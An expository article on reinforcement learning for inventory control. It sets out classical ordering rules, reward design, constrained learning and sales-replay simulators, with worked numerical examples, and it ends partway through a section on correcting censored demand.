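# Reinforcement learning for logistics and inventory control: its track record and its safety problems

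## The ordering problem and the classical rules

Inventory control means deciding how much stock to order and when. A shop, warehouse or factory makes this decision at regular intervals for every product it carries, before it knows how much customers will want. Logistics adds decisions about moving the goods, such as which vehicle serves which job. Operations researchers have derived mathematical rules for such problems since the early twentieth century. Reinforcement learning is a newer way to find a rule. A program tries out decisions in a simulated or real operation, scores the results, and adjusts itself so that better-scoring decisions become more likely. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon has run successful experiments with a learned buying policy, JD.com has implemented a related system,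 and Alibaba has moved in the same direction. One such policy may order many products with little human attention, so a fault in it can empty shelves or fill warehouses before anyone steps in.

The basic ordering problem involves a single product, which an inventory system counts as one stock-keeping unit, or SKU. At the start of each period, say a week, the planner knows how much stock is on the shelf and how much is on its way, and places an order. The goods arrive after a delay called the lead time. Meanwhile, customers buy an amount that nobody can predict exactly. Leftover stock costs money to store, ties up capital, and may spoil. If the product runs out, the seller loses a sale and may lose the customer.

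What happens to unmet demand matters a great deal for the theory. Under backlog, customers wait and the next delivery serves them first. Under lost sales, they go elsewhere. Much of the classical work assumes backlog, but Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, cite survey estimates that only 15 to 23 percent of customers will delay a purchase when an item is out of stock. For a retailer with competitors, then, lost sales are the more realistic assumption. (They also leave a gap in the sales records, which show what people bought and not what they wanted; this is the problem of censored demand.)

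Researchers state the whole problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of repeated decisions made of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The state is everything relevant that the planner knows: stock on hand, each outstanding order with its due date, and any information about future demand. The action is the order quantity. The transition leads from one state to the next. When orders arrive at once and unmet demand disappears, it is

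next stock = max(stock + order − demand, 0).

Under backlog, the maximum drops out and stock can go below zero, with negative stock representing waiting customers. The reward is the score for the period. Madeka and colleagues use cash flow, which is revenue from units sold minus the cost of units bought, while the classical theory mostly minimises holding and shortage costs. Most models treat demand as exogenous, meaning that the size of an order does not affect it.

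A policy is a rule that maps the state to an action, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over many periods. Dynamic programming does this by working backwards from the last period, computing the best order for every possible state and the expected cost of continuing from there. This method is exact, but it is feasible only when there are few states. Reinforcement learning instead uses sampled runs of the process, so it doesn't have to enumerate the states, but it generally doesn't guarantee finding the best policy.

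### The newsvendor ratio

The simplest case has one period and no lead time. A newspaper seller must decide in the morning how many copies to stock. Each unsold copy costs h, and each customer who leaves without a copy costs b. Let y be the number of copies stocked and F(y) the probability that demand is y or less.

Now add one more unit. With probability F(y) nobody wants it, and it costs h. With probability 1 − F(y) somebody does, and it saves b. Adding units pays until the two effects balance:

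h · F(y) = b · (1 − F(y)), which gives F(y) = b/(b + h).

The best stock is therefore the level that covers demand with probability b/(b + h), the newsvendor ratio. The two costs, b and h, affect this level only through their ratio.

Suppose each unit short costs 9 and each unit left over costs 1 to hold. The ratio is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, so the stock should cover demand in nine periods out of ten. If demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the right stock level is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126. The expected cost is about 35 per period. A planner who stocked the average demand of 100 would pay about 80, because half of all periods would end in a shortage, and a missing unit costs more than a leftover one.

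With a lead time of four periods, an order placed today has to last until the next order can arrive, five periods from now. Stock on hand and on order, including today's order, must therefore cover five periods of demand. Mean demand over those periods is 500. If demand is independent from period to period, the standard deviation grows only by the square root of five, from 20 to about 44.7, because strong and weak periods partly cancel. The target is 500 + 1.28 × 44.7, or about 557, and the safety margin rises from 26 units to 57.

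### Base-stock and (s,S) policies

A base-stock policy applies such a target repeatedly. Each time, it orders enough to raise the inventory position to the target. The inventory position is stock on hand plus stock ordered but not yet received, minus any backlog. With a target of 557 and an inventory position of 450, the order is 107. As long as the target doesn't change, each order replaces what customers took since the last one.

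*Stochastic Inventory Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, gives the standard proof that this simple rule is the best of all possible rules, including those that use the whole history of sales. Let G(y) be the expected cost of raising stock to y now and acting optimally afterwards. If G is convex (bowl-shaped) with its lowest point at S, the best decision is to order up to S when stock is below S and to order nothing otherwise. The proof shows that G is convex in every period by working backwards from the final cost, which is convex by assumption. If the cost from the next period onwards is convex, it stays convex after averaging over random demand, adding this period's convex holding and shortage costs, and choosing the best order.

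The result assumes that demand is independent from one period to the next and follows a known distribution, that unmet demand is carried over as backlog, that the cost of an order is proportional to its size, with no fixed charge, and that orders can be any size. Real warehouses violate most of these assumptions. The proof in the notes also assumes that goods arrive immediately, but with backlog, a fixed lead time changes the argument little. Stock at the end of the period in which today's order arrives equals today's inventory position, after ordering, minus all demand from now until the end of that period, so the inventory position can replace the stock level throughout the proof.

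When every order carries a fixed cost K, for a truck or for paperwork, whatever its size, topping up by a few units each week is wasteful. Under the (s,S) policy, the firm waits until the inventory position has fallen to s or below and then orders up to S. The economist Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that a policy of this form is optimal. The proof was difficult because, with a fixed cost, G may no longer be bowl-shaped and can have several dips. Scarf introduced a weaker property, K-convexity, which allows dips but ensures that once stock has reached s, no higher level is cheaper by more than K, so a further order is never worthwhile. The trigger s is the point below S at which G(s) = G(S) + K, where the saving from ordering exactly covers the fixed cost.

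The time between orders depends on the fixed cost per order, K. The classical economic order quantity, √(2K × demand rate / h), balances this cost against the cost of holding extra stock, and *A 1.932 Guarantee for (r, Q) Policies* (Hu, 2026) still uses it to set lot sizes. In the running example, a fixed cost of 200 gives a lot of √(2 × 200 × 100 / 1) = 200 units, or an order roughly every two periods.

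Scarf's theorem proved fairly robust for the kind of problem it addressed. Edward Zabel's 1962 paper *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory* reduced the theorem's requirements on the other costs to one, that expected holding and shortage cost be convex. A year later, Donald Iglehart's *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* extended the result to an infinite horizon and obtained similar results for delayed delivery.

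These rules cover a single stocking point. Andrew Clark and Scarf studied a chain of them in *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem*, also from 1960. Installation 1 draws its stock from installation 2, installation 2 from installation 3, and so on, so the wait for a delivery depends on whether the supplier has the goods. Clark and Scarf tracked each stage's echelon stock, which is everything at that stage and further down the chain, minus the backlog at the end. Base-stock policies on echelon inventory positions are optimal, and each target comes from minimising a cost function of a single variable. *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems* (van Houtum, 2006) lists the conditions for this result: a single line of stages under central control, fixed lead times, demand with an unchanging distribution, backlogging of unmet demand, and costs that split into a convex part for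 each echelon. The result also holds for assembly systems, where parts converge. For a warehouse that supplies several shops, as in most retail chains, it holds only with an added "balance assumption" (roughly, that stock never ends up stranded at the wrong shop).

### Where the proofs stop

A base-stock policy can order badly when unmet demand is lost instead of backlogged. Suppose two warehouses each have a lead time of four periods, an inventory position of 400, and demand of exactly 100 per period. The first has all 400 units on the shelf. The second has an empty shelf and a delivery of 400 due in three periods. Under backlog, both will have served four periods of demand and have nothing left by the time an order placed today arrives. Under lost sales, the second warehouse turns 300 customers away, receives its 400 units, sells 100, and still has 300 on the shelf when today's order arrives.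 It should therefore order much less than the first, but a base-stock policy orders the same amount for both because it depends only on the inventory position.

Samuel Karlin and Scarf had already shown that base-stock policies are not optimal under lost sales with a lead time of one period. For longer lead times, nobody has found a simple description of the optimal policy. It depends on every outstanding order separately, and the number of states grows exponentially with the lead time. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (Goldberg, Katz-Rogozhnikov and colleagues, 2012) cites a computation by Paul Zipkin, an operations researcher at Duke University, in which the dynamic program for a single product with a lead time of four periods had 228,581 states.

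Goldberg and colleagues also proved that, with costs and demand held fixed, ordering the same quantity every period regardless of stock comes arbitrarily close to optimal as the lead time grows. So much random demand falls between placing an order and receiving it that the current stock level is almost no help in predicting the stock level when the order arrives. Even at a lead time of four, the best constant order in Zipkin's test cases never cost more than twice the optimum, and in 38 percent of them it cost at most 1.12 times the optimum. More sophisticated ordering rules have the most to offer at intermediate lead times, which are long enough that the base-stock theorem no longer applies but short enough that the current state is still informative.

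In *Old and New Methods for Lost-Sales Inventory Systems*, Zipkin (2008) tested several rules and found that the standard base-stock policy "performs badly", while several others did reasonably well. Hu has since bounded the loss for a firm whose customers arrive at random one at a time (a Poisson process) and which can reorder at any moment with no fixed charge. The best base-stock policy then costs at most √2, about 1.41, times the optimum, whatever the lead time and the lost-sales penalty, so no other policy, learned or not, can save more than about 29 percent against it. Tong and Xu (2026), in *Improved Asymptotic Approximation Guarantees for Continuous-Review Lost-Sales and Dual-Sourcing Inventory Models*, show that when lead time and penalty grow large together, the better of base-stock and constant ordering is within a factor of 1.249 of the optimum, which leaves at most 20 percent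 to save. These bounds are useful for judging reports of large savings from learned policies, but they assume steady demand at a known rate. For demand that changes over time but stays independent between periods, Hu cites a looser guarantee from Levi and colleagues (2008) for a different rule, the dual-balancing policy, which weighs the expected holding cost of each order against the expected cost of lost sales and costs at most twice the optimum.

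The theorem also fails for perishable goods, in this case because units of stock are no longer interchangeable. A shop with 300 cartons of milk that expire tomorrow should order differently from one with 300 that last a week, even though their inventory positions are the same. The state must therefore record how many units have one period of life left, how many have two, and so on. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem using a state made up of three lists: stock by remaining life, orders by arrival date, and waiting customers by how long they have waited. Limiting how long customers will wait lets the same formulation cover lost sales, where customers don't wait at all, and the cases between lost sales and full backlog.

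The third complication is a second supplier. Suppose the regular supplier delivers in sixteen days and an express one delivers in two, at a higher price. An express order can overtake regular orders already on the way, so their individual due dates matter again. Since 1964, optimal policies can be found when the two lead times differ by a single period, under suitable costs. For larger differences, Xin (2015) wrote in *Asymptotic optimality of Tailored Base-Surge policies in dual-sourcing inventory systems* that the problem had been unsolved for over 40 years. Practitioners have good approximations. A dual-index policy keeps two targets, one for all outstanding orders and one for those due within the express lead time. A tailored base-surge policy orders a constant amount from the regular supplier and uses the express supplier to fill the gaps. Tong and Xu prove that the better of these two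 policies costs at most 1.6 times the optimum when the difference in lead times and the express premium grow together, given a large enough backlog cost.

Simple rules are also still improving. Chen and colleagues had large language models propose short ordering formulas, while a numerical program fitted the parameters and scored the results on 15,600 problem instances. The formulas they found beat the older simple rules in aggregate. One of them starts with the capped base-stock policy (a base-stock policy with a maximum order) and adds a further limit that depends on the size of the last order, which stops stock piling up from consecutive large orders. For a lead time of three periods and certain demand and cost conditions, they proved that a version of this rule is strictly better than every capped base-stock policy in the class they considered. Because the simple rules keep changing,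 anyone who compares reinforcement learning with "the classical rules" has to specify which rules they mean and as of what date.

### Forecast first, then order

Companies rarely face the stationary demand that the theorems assume. The traditional practice, which Maggiar and colleagues describe as "predict, then optimize", adapts the theory to changing demand by using two systems. The first, tuned for accuracy, forecasts demand. The second takes the forecast as given and computes the order, typically with a newsvendor or base-stock formula. If the forecast for the next five periods rises to a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 30 per period, the target in the running example rises from 557 to 650 + 1.28 × 67.1, about 736, and the order increases accordingly. The arrangement is easy to understand. Planners can inspect the forecast and the cost ratio separately, and when an order looks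 odd, they can usually find out which of the two caused it.

Its weakness lies in how the two systems connect. A forecasting model that minimises squared error gives equal weight to an error of 20 units in either direction, although in the example one direction costs nine times as much as the other. Forecasting the whole distribution fixes this, but the second system still has to combine the periods, and it usually assumes that they are independent. Suppose instead that the forecast errs by the same amount in all five periods, as it might when a product suddenly becomes fashionable. The standard deviation over five periods is then 100 rather than 44.7, and a target of 557 covers demand about 72 percent of the time instead of the 90 percent the planner expects. Covering demand 90 percent of the time would require a target of 628.

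The ordering formula also typically assumes backlog and a fixed lead time, while Madeka and colleagues model suppliers whose delivery times are random, so a later order may arrive before an earlier one. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, a benchmark for ordering methods, point out more generally that a rule that does well under stable demand, short lead times and backlog may fail under demand shocks, lost sales or a change in the supply network. These limits don't make predict-then-optimise a bad method, but they do mean that accurate forecasts don't guarantee low costs.

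### The proposal to learn the policy

The alternative is to let a program search for an ordering rule, judging each candidate by the final cost. Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the firm Unica Technologies gave an early demonstration in 1997. They called their method neuro-dynamic programming, which Bertsekas explains in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* is another name for reinforcement learning. It replaces the exact cost of continuing from each state, which dynamic programming would compute, with an approximation learned from simulation.

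In *A Neuro-Dynamic Programming Approach to Retailer Inventory Management*, Van Roy, Bertsekas and colleagues began with a small problem that had one warehouse, one store and three state variables. Their first two algorithms produced policies far worse than an order-up-to rule. The second improved when they added exploration, making small random changes to the orders during training. It then reached an average cost of 52.6, still slightly higher than the 51.7 of the best order-up-to rule.

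The gains appeared in larger supply networks. With ten stores and 33 state variables, the learned policy cost 1179 per day and the best order-up-to rule 1302. In a second case, with longer delays and 46 variables, the learned policy cost 1318 and the rule 1449, again a saving of about nine percent. In the first case, a weighted sum of 22 hand-picked quantities did slightly better than a small neural network given the same inputs, so neural networks contributed little to the savings. Demand in the simulator was independent from day to day and its distribution never changed, so the savings came from using more of the state rather than from following trends. The order-up-to rule had two constants, one for the warehouse and one shared by all stores, whereas the learned policy chose the warehouse order and the store target afresh each day. The researchers said the method needed further work before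 it could benefit a real retailer.

Others applied the idea to whole supply chains. Firms that order separately can amplify one another's swings in orders, a problem known as the bullwhip effect. Giannoccaro and Pontrandolfo (2002), in *Inventory Management in Supply Chains*, proposed setting the orders at every stage together. They modelled the chain as an MDP, simulated it, and used reinforcement learning to find a near-optimal policy for the average reward of the whole chain. According to Madeka and colleagues, the learned policy beat the integrated policies used for comparison, in a model with fixed prices and all unmet demand backlogged. Pontrandolfo, Gosavi and colleagues (2002), in *Global supply chain management*, applied the approach to a production network spread over several regions.

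*Intelligent Supply Chain Management Using Adaptive Critic Learning* (2003) studied adaptivity in the stricter sense, meaning a policy that responds as demand itself changes. Its neural networks controlled a combined inventory and distribution system under nonstationary demand and did better than fixed policies that are optimal in theory. The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because a fixed policy is optimal only for the demand it was computed for, and a company with a forecasting system adjusts its targets. The base-stock rule whose target moved from 557 to 736 is also adaptive. A good forecast followed by a good formula is a harder benchmark. To beat it, a learned policy has to gain from what the formula leaves out: correlated forecast errors, customers who do not wait, and deliveries that come late or out of order.

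## Stating costs, targets and hard limits

Training improves a policy only on what its reward measures, so a firm has to turn its aims into a formula first. The simplest candidate is cash flow. For each product and period, Madeka and colleagues compute

reward = price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × order.

Later periods count slightly less, because money tied up in stock could earn a return elsewhere.

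This formula implies charges for running out and for holding stock, though it states neither explicitly. Suppose that periods are weeks, that orders arrive immediately, and that leftovers can be sold the following week. A missing unit then costs the seller the margin, price − cost. A leftover unit costs only the interest from paying for it a week early, (1 − γ) × cost, where γ is the weekly discount factor. The newsvendor ratio becomes (price − cost)/(price − γ × cost). With γ = 0.998, the seller should stock enough of a product that costs 6 and sells for 10 to cover demand in 99.7 percent of weeks. If the product costs 9.90 and sells for 10, the target falls to 83 percent. The target depends on the margin, not on how badly customers need the product.

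The second candidate is the classical sum of shortage and holding costs, which charges b for every unit short and h for every unit left over. The total is a sum of daily costs, so each order gets its own score during training. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an account of Alibaba's ordering system for its shopping platform Tmall, used this sum for experiments on artificial data but not for real products. Firms find b and h hard to quantify, and because unmet demand goes unrecorded, they can't count the units short either.

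Alibaba therefore uses two quantities that it can read from its records:

stockout rate = days that end out of stock / all days

turnover time = average end-of-day stock / average daily sales

If an item averages 600 units left at the end of the day and sells an average of 50 a day, its turnover time is 12 days. Because turnover time is a ratio of two averages, it can't be divided exactly into a score for each order. Alibaba approximates each order's score by computing turnover time over the days between that order's arrival and the next.

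The training objective is a weighted sum of stockout rate and turnover time. In the tests that Xie and colleagues report, one percentage point of stockout rate counted as much as roughly two days of turnover time, so training amounted to minimising 2 × stockout rate (in points) + turnover time (in days). Suppose a new policy adds 0.5 points of stockouts and saves 1.5 days. The score changes by 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the new policy counts as better, as it would with any saving of more than one day.

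The choice of weight can decide which policy ranks higher. In a test on 5,000 past product histories, one policy had a turnover time 2.81 days shorter than the version Alibaba favoured, but its stockout rate was 2.18 points higher. At two days per point, the extra stockouts count as 4.36 days, so the policy scores 1.55 days worse overall. It would have scored 0.63 days better at one day per point, although retraining with that weight would have changed both policies. Managers make this choice, perhaps without thinking of it in these terms, when they set service and turnover goals in Alibaba's operational system, which converts the goals into reward weights.

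### What the averages leave out

A policy can lower the stockout rate and still lose more sales, because the rate counts every stockout day equally, however many customers it affects. Suppose a policy prevents ten stockout days for items that sell two units a day and causes five for items that sell 2,000 a day. The stockout rate falls, but the policy has saved at most 20 sales, and if only a tenth of the demand for the bestsellers goes unmet on those five days, it has lost 1,000.

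An average also doesn't show where the shortages fall. Alibaba's system covers more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, so a rise of half a percentage point in the stockout rate would leave about 5,000 more of them out of stock at the end of each day. The average would be the same whether these were a different 5,000 each day or always the same ones, such as those serving one region.

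Xie and colleagues break down their turnover result by sales volume, but not their stockout result. In April 2025, the learned policy cut turnover time by 4.04 days for the fastest-selling domestic products and by 0.64 days for the slowest, with no change in the average stockout rate. Stockouts could have risen for some classes of product and fallen for others without changing that average.

The same omission matters more for essential goods. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (Hasturk, Roodbergen and colleagues, 2025) models truck deliveries of hydrogen from one supplier to places such as filling stations, residential areas and factories. Its objective combines transport, storage and lost-sales costs with income from selling surplus hydrogen. Unless the planner sets a higher penalty for homes, a kilogram missing from a heating system counts no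 more than a kilogram missing from a filling station. Demand may also fall after a stockout, but models with exogenous demand count only the immediate lost sale.

### Limits and their prices

A firm can also take an aim out of the weighted sum and state it as a limit. A constrained MDP adds a second score to the ordinary MDP, called the cost, and a threshold d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

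where J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. "Cost" here need not mean money. It could be the stock that exceeds a warehouse's capacity, or the unmet demand for a list of essential products. The second choice would address the problem with hydrogen for homes, provided somebody thinks to write it down.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price on the limit. The Lagrangian, given in this form by *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, is

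L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy using the current penalty weight λ. The second raises λ if the policy's J_C exceeded the limit d and lowers it otherwise, usually by λ ← max(0, λ + α × (J_C − d)), where α is a small step size. If training converges, λ is just large enough to keep the policy within the limit.

A warehouse that stocks 100 products like the one in the newsvendor example (shortage cost 9, holding cost 1, best stock level 126) has about 2,660 unsold units in an average period. If it has room for only 1,650, the planner can add a storage price λ to each product's holding cost. The holding cost becomes 1 + λ, and the newsvendor ratio becomes 9/(10 + λ). At λ = 2, the ratio is 0.75, the stock level falls to about 113, and average leftovers fall to about 1,650. The planner can still treat each product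 separately, because only the storage price connects them.

This solution meets the limit only on average. If demand is independent across products, total leftovers have a standard deviation of about 160 units, and the warehouse overflows in roughly half of all periods. To meet the limit in, say, 95 percent of periods, a planner needs a price of about 3, which gives a stock level of 110 and average leftovers of about 1,400. If all the products tend to sell badly at the same time, that price is too low.

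A limit that must hold at every step is much stricter. Demand could be zero, so total stock could never exceed 1,650, which is 16.5 units of a product that sells 100. A limit on orders, which the planner controls, is far easier to guarantee than a limit on leftover stock, which depends on demand.

### Experiments with limits on average

In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) tested the pricing method on Amazon data. They let the storage price vary over time and trained a neural network, the "neural coordinator", to forecast the prices that would keep stock within upcoming capacity limits. The buying policy takes these prices as inputs. Amazon's history contains only one sequence of capacity limits, so the researchers generated 100 artificial ones, with sudden changes like those caused by a warehouse opening or closing.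 They simulated orders for 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023.

Without a storage price, the learned policy exceeded capacity by 31.4 percent on average and earned 102.1, on a scale where an unconstrained base-stock policy earns 100. With the coordinator, the average excess fell to 2.4 percent and the reward to 100.7, so respecting the limits most of the time lowered the reward by about 1.4 percent. But the policy still exceeded capacity by more than 10 percent in 10.7 percent of all weeks, and in 20.1 percent of the weeks when capacity was tight. A base-stock policy with conventional price-setting did worse on every measure, exceeding capacity by that much in 17.6 percent of all weeks and earning 99.1. Eisenach and colleagues point out that many of their artificial limits were tighter than a real retailer would tolerate, since the retailer would build more space.

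An earlier experiment suggested that compliance causes a much larger loss of performance. *Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization* (Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2023) simulated a single product moving through a chain of stages. Each order was supposed to stay within the supplier's production capacity and stock. The experiment counted each time an order broke one of these limits, whether by one unit or a thousand, and allowed the policy 15 violations per run.

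The study compared four algorithms, with ten training runs each. TRPO, which changes the policy in small steps, does not take the limit into account. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) takes it into account in each step. Sauté TRPO gives the policy its remaining allowance as an input and imposes a prohibitive penalty once the allowance is used up. DCPO, the study's own method, extends CPO by learning the whole probability distribution of future violations and becoming more cautious as the limit gets closer.

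| Algorithm | Average return (DCPO = 1) | Average violations (limit 15) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.12 | 37.4 |
| CPO | 1.50 | 18.5 |
| DCPO | 1.00 | 14.3 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.79 | 11.4 |

DCPO met the limit on average, though some runs broke it, while CPO exceeded it in every test run. DCPO earned less than half as much as TRPO, but this gap overstates the cost of the limit. The researchers had switched off the simulator's own enforcement, so TRPO could profit from goods that no real supplier could have delivered. An allowance of 15 impossible orders also makes little practical sense, because a firm needs a policy that never places them.

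Later tests were broader and gave mixed results. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, ran eight constrained algorithms on planning problems from logistics, power and chemical production. The inventory problem had eleven supply routes linking raw-material suppliers, producers, distributors and a retailer over 30 days. It was among the easier problems. At least one algorithm came within 35 percent of the best possible reward while keeping its violation score below 25. The most reliable algorithm overall, a version of TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty, stayed below that threshold in only five of the problems. Nearly all the problems were deterministic, and a conventional optimisation solver could find the best plan for them without breaking any limit. These algorithms therefore have little to offer when demand is known in advance. The argument for using them depends on uncertain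 demand, which the inventory test did not include.

### Caps and projection

Hard limits on orders require a different mechanism, which changes the order before it goes out. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares this kind of override with a Lagrangian penalty on standard control tasks outside logistics. On a pendulum task, a policy trained with the penalty broke the limit 7.95 percent of the time at its best, and 43 percent on average by the end of training. A policy with an override that replaced unsafe actions had no violations, by construction.

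The simplest override in inventory control is an order cap. If a faulty forecast leads the policy to propose 50,000 units and the cap is 500, the supplier receives an order for 500. This may still be the wrong quantity, but the cap limits the damage. A cap doesn't prevent orders that are too small. Guarding against a policy that stops ordering insulin, for example, requires a minimum order or an alarm.

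Caps become more complicated when products share resources. Suppose a policy proposes 80 units of A and 60 of B, but the truck holds 100. Scaling both orders down by the same proportion gives about 57 and 43. Now suppose the supplier of B can deliver only 35. Scaling until B fits gives 47 and 35, which leaves almost a fifth of the truck empty. Projection instead finds the feasible pair of orders closest to the proposal, by minimising

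w_A × (x_A − 80)² + w_B × (x_B − 60)²

subject to both limits. With equal weights the answer is 65 and 35, a full truck.

The weights also determine which product goes short. If only the truck limit applies, projection with equal weights takes 20 units from each product, leaving 60 and 40. If A has three times the weight of B, projection takes 10 from A and 30 from B. A firm could protect an essential product by deliberately giving it a larger weight.

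Researchers disagree about how well projection works with learning. Hasturk and colleagues found that repairing infeasible orders made learning worse in their hydrogen problem. They instead used an optimisation program to choose among feasible deliveries each day, based on a learned estimate of future costs. With this method, they solved cases with up to 15 customers and six vehicles. *Deep Policy Iteration with Integer Programming for Inventory Management* takes a similar approach and reports average improvements of up to 14.7 percent over other learning algorithms and common ordering rules.

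*Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (Helm, Doerr and colleagues, 2026) keeps projection but makes it part of training. A neural network proposes quantities, the projection makes them feasible, and a final step rounds them to whole units without breaking a limit. Replacing that last step with plain rounding down raised costs by up to 35.9 percent. During training, the program calculates how changing the proposal would change the projected order, so the network can adjust to the limits. Training failed without this calculation. This may explain some of the disagreement, since a network can't learn much about the effect of projection if that effect is left out of its training signal.

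In simulated production networks with 40 products, the full method cost up to 15.3 percent less than a well-tuned echelon base-stock policy. The savings were largest where capacity was tight and demand variable. On a 14-product benchmark from ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, the method saved only 0.9 to 1.8 percent over the best known policy. Every order was feasible in both tests. But the rounding step assumes that reducing a feasible order always leaves it feasible, which is true of limits on trucks, machines and materials but not of a minimum delivery to a hospital.

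Limits on stock remain harder to enforce than limits on orders. Lim and Bloem (2026), in *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs*, tried to make stock limits hold at every step. Their method allows less and less net inflow as stock approaches its limit, and each week a small optimisation program picks orders that satisfy this condition. They prove that the limits hold with probability one, under assumptions that include continuous control. But the working version acts only once a week, and it allows shared limits to be exceeded, at a penalty, when no order can satisfy every constraint.

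In a simulation of 50 products over two years, the policy kept goods in transit within their limits almost perfectly, but it exceeded the limit on warehouse stock in 81.5 percent of simulated weeks, by 5 percent on average and by 52 percent at worst. An order changes the amount in transit immediately but reaches the warehouse only later, when the planner can no longer cancel it. The policy also met only 56 percent of demand. Much of that shortfall may have been unavoidable because the limits were very tight; without them, average stock was nine times as high. Even a policy that kept within a limit on total stock could leave most products out of stock because, as Lim and Bloem note, such a limit applies equally to an even spread across products and a pile of one product.

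## Building a simulator from sales history

Training an ordering policy takes far more trial orders than any firm would place with real money, so the policy is trained in a simulator. A simulator that draws demand from a fixed distribution, like the one Van Roy and colleagues used, leaves out the effects of holidays, fashions and competitors' price cuts. Large retailers now replay their own sales records instead.

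Replay relies on demand being exogenous. If 160 customers wanted a product in some week last year, they would have wanted it whether the retailer had ordered 50 units or 500. The simulator can therefore keep the recorded demand, swap in any ordering policy, and work out what would have happened to the stock. Madeka and colleagues treat four quantities this way for each product and week: demand, selling price, purchase cost and lead time. They include price, even though retailers set their own, by arguing that when a retailer matches its competitors' prices, those competitors determine its price changes. *ORPR* (2025) describes a similar simulator at JD.com, which replays demand and arrivals as they occurred, so the training data includes surges such as the Double 11 shopping festival without anyone having to model them.

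The simulator computes everything that orders do affect. In the version given by Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, each week follows four equations:

arrivals = the sum of earlier orders whose lead time ends this week

stock = last week's leftovers + arrivals

sales = min(demand, stock)

leftovers = max(stock − demand, 0)

The reward is again cash flow. The steps are plain arithmetic, so a program can also compute gradients through them, and some training methods use these gradients.

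Suppose a product costs 6, sells for 10, and arrives one week after the order. There are 120 units in stock at the start, and the record covers four weeks. One policy orders 100 units every week, and the other is a base-stock policy with a target of 260 units.

| Week | Recorded demand | Constant order: stock | Constant order: sales | Base-stock: stock | Base-stock: order | Base-stock: sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
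| 1 | 80 | 120 | 80 | 120 | 140 | 80 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 120 | 180 | 80 | 120 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 140 | 120 | 90 |
| 4 | 160 | 130 | 130 | 170 | 90 | 160 |

The constant policy sells 420 units and turns away 30 customers in week 4. The base-stock policy sells 450 and has 10 units left. Orders placed in week 4 arrive after the replay ends, so they don't count. With leftovers valued at cost, the constant policy earns 420 × 10 − 300 × 6 = 2,400, and the base-stock policy earns 450 × 10 − 340 × 6 + 10 × 6 = 2,520.

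Whoever builds the simulator has to choose a value for the stock left at the end of a run. Madeka and colleagues point out that a policy will learn to buy cautiously if the simulator discards leftover stock, and to overbuy if the supplier takes it back at a high price, but the options they tried made no substantial difference to their results. They used data on 80,000 products, with 104 weeks for training, and treated each product's history as one run of the simulator.

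### Demand that the records miss

Now suppose the retailer was using the constant policy during those four weeks. Its records for week 4 show sales of 130, although demand was 160. If the simulator treats sales as demand, the base-stock policy also sells 130 units in week 4, ends with 40 left over, and earns 2,400. It no longer has an advantage over the constant policy, and any charge for storage would make it look worse. The simulator leaves out the customers who would have bought the extra stock, so carrying that stock can never increase earnings.

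This censoring of demand can also get worse over time when orders are based on recorded sales. Suppose a grocer sells strawberries that don't keep overnight. Demand is 80 on half of all days and 120 on the other half. The grocer starts by stocking 100 a day and resets the daily order each month to the average of the previous month's daily sales. In the first month, daily sales are 80 or 100, so the new order is 90. In the second month, they are 80 or 90, so the order falls to 85, then to 82.5, and continues towards 80. Average demand is still 100, but the sales records leave out customers who came after the strawberries sold out.

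*FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measures how stockouts bias sales records, using hourly data from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer, on 863 perishable products in 898 stores. Less than 2 percent of products were out of stock after the morning delivery, but 26 percent were by eight in the evening, so the records miss evening demand most. A forecasting model trained on raw sales underestimated demand by 7.4 percent overall and by 11.5 percent for the fastest sellers. Filling in estimated demand for the out-of-stock hours reduced the overall bias to below 1 percent with the best method.

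The individual estimates were still rough. To test them, the researchers hid known sales figures and had several models reconstruct them. The best model's errors added up to about 28 percent of sales. For slow-moving products, the correction often overshot. With one combination of methods, a forecast that had been 1 percent too low became 12 percent too high, which would lead a policy to overstock those products.

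### Two corrections, and what they can't recover

Online retailers have a clue that most shops lack, because people keep opening the product page after the stock has run out. Madeka and colleagues use these page views to estimate the missing demand:

corrected demand = sales while in stock + conversion rate × page views while out of stock

The conversion rate is the share of page views that lead to a purchase. Suppose that in week 4 of the example, the page had 2,600 views before the product ran out and 600 afterwards. The 130 sales give a conversion rate of 5 percent, so the 600 later views would have led to 30 more sales, and the corrected demand is 160. The formula assumes that later visitors would have bought at the expected rate. It can overestimate demand if people check the page repeatedly in the hope of a delivery, or underestimate it if people don't visit because they've heard that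 the product is sold out.

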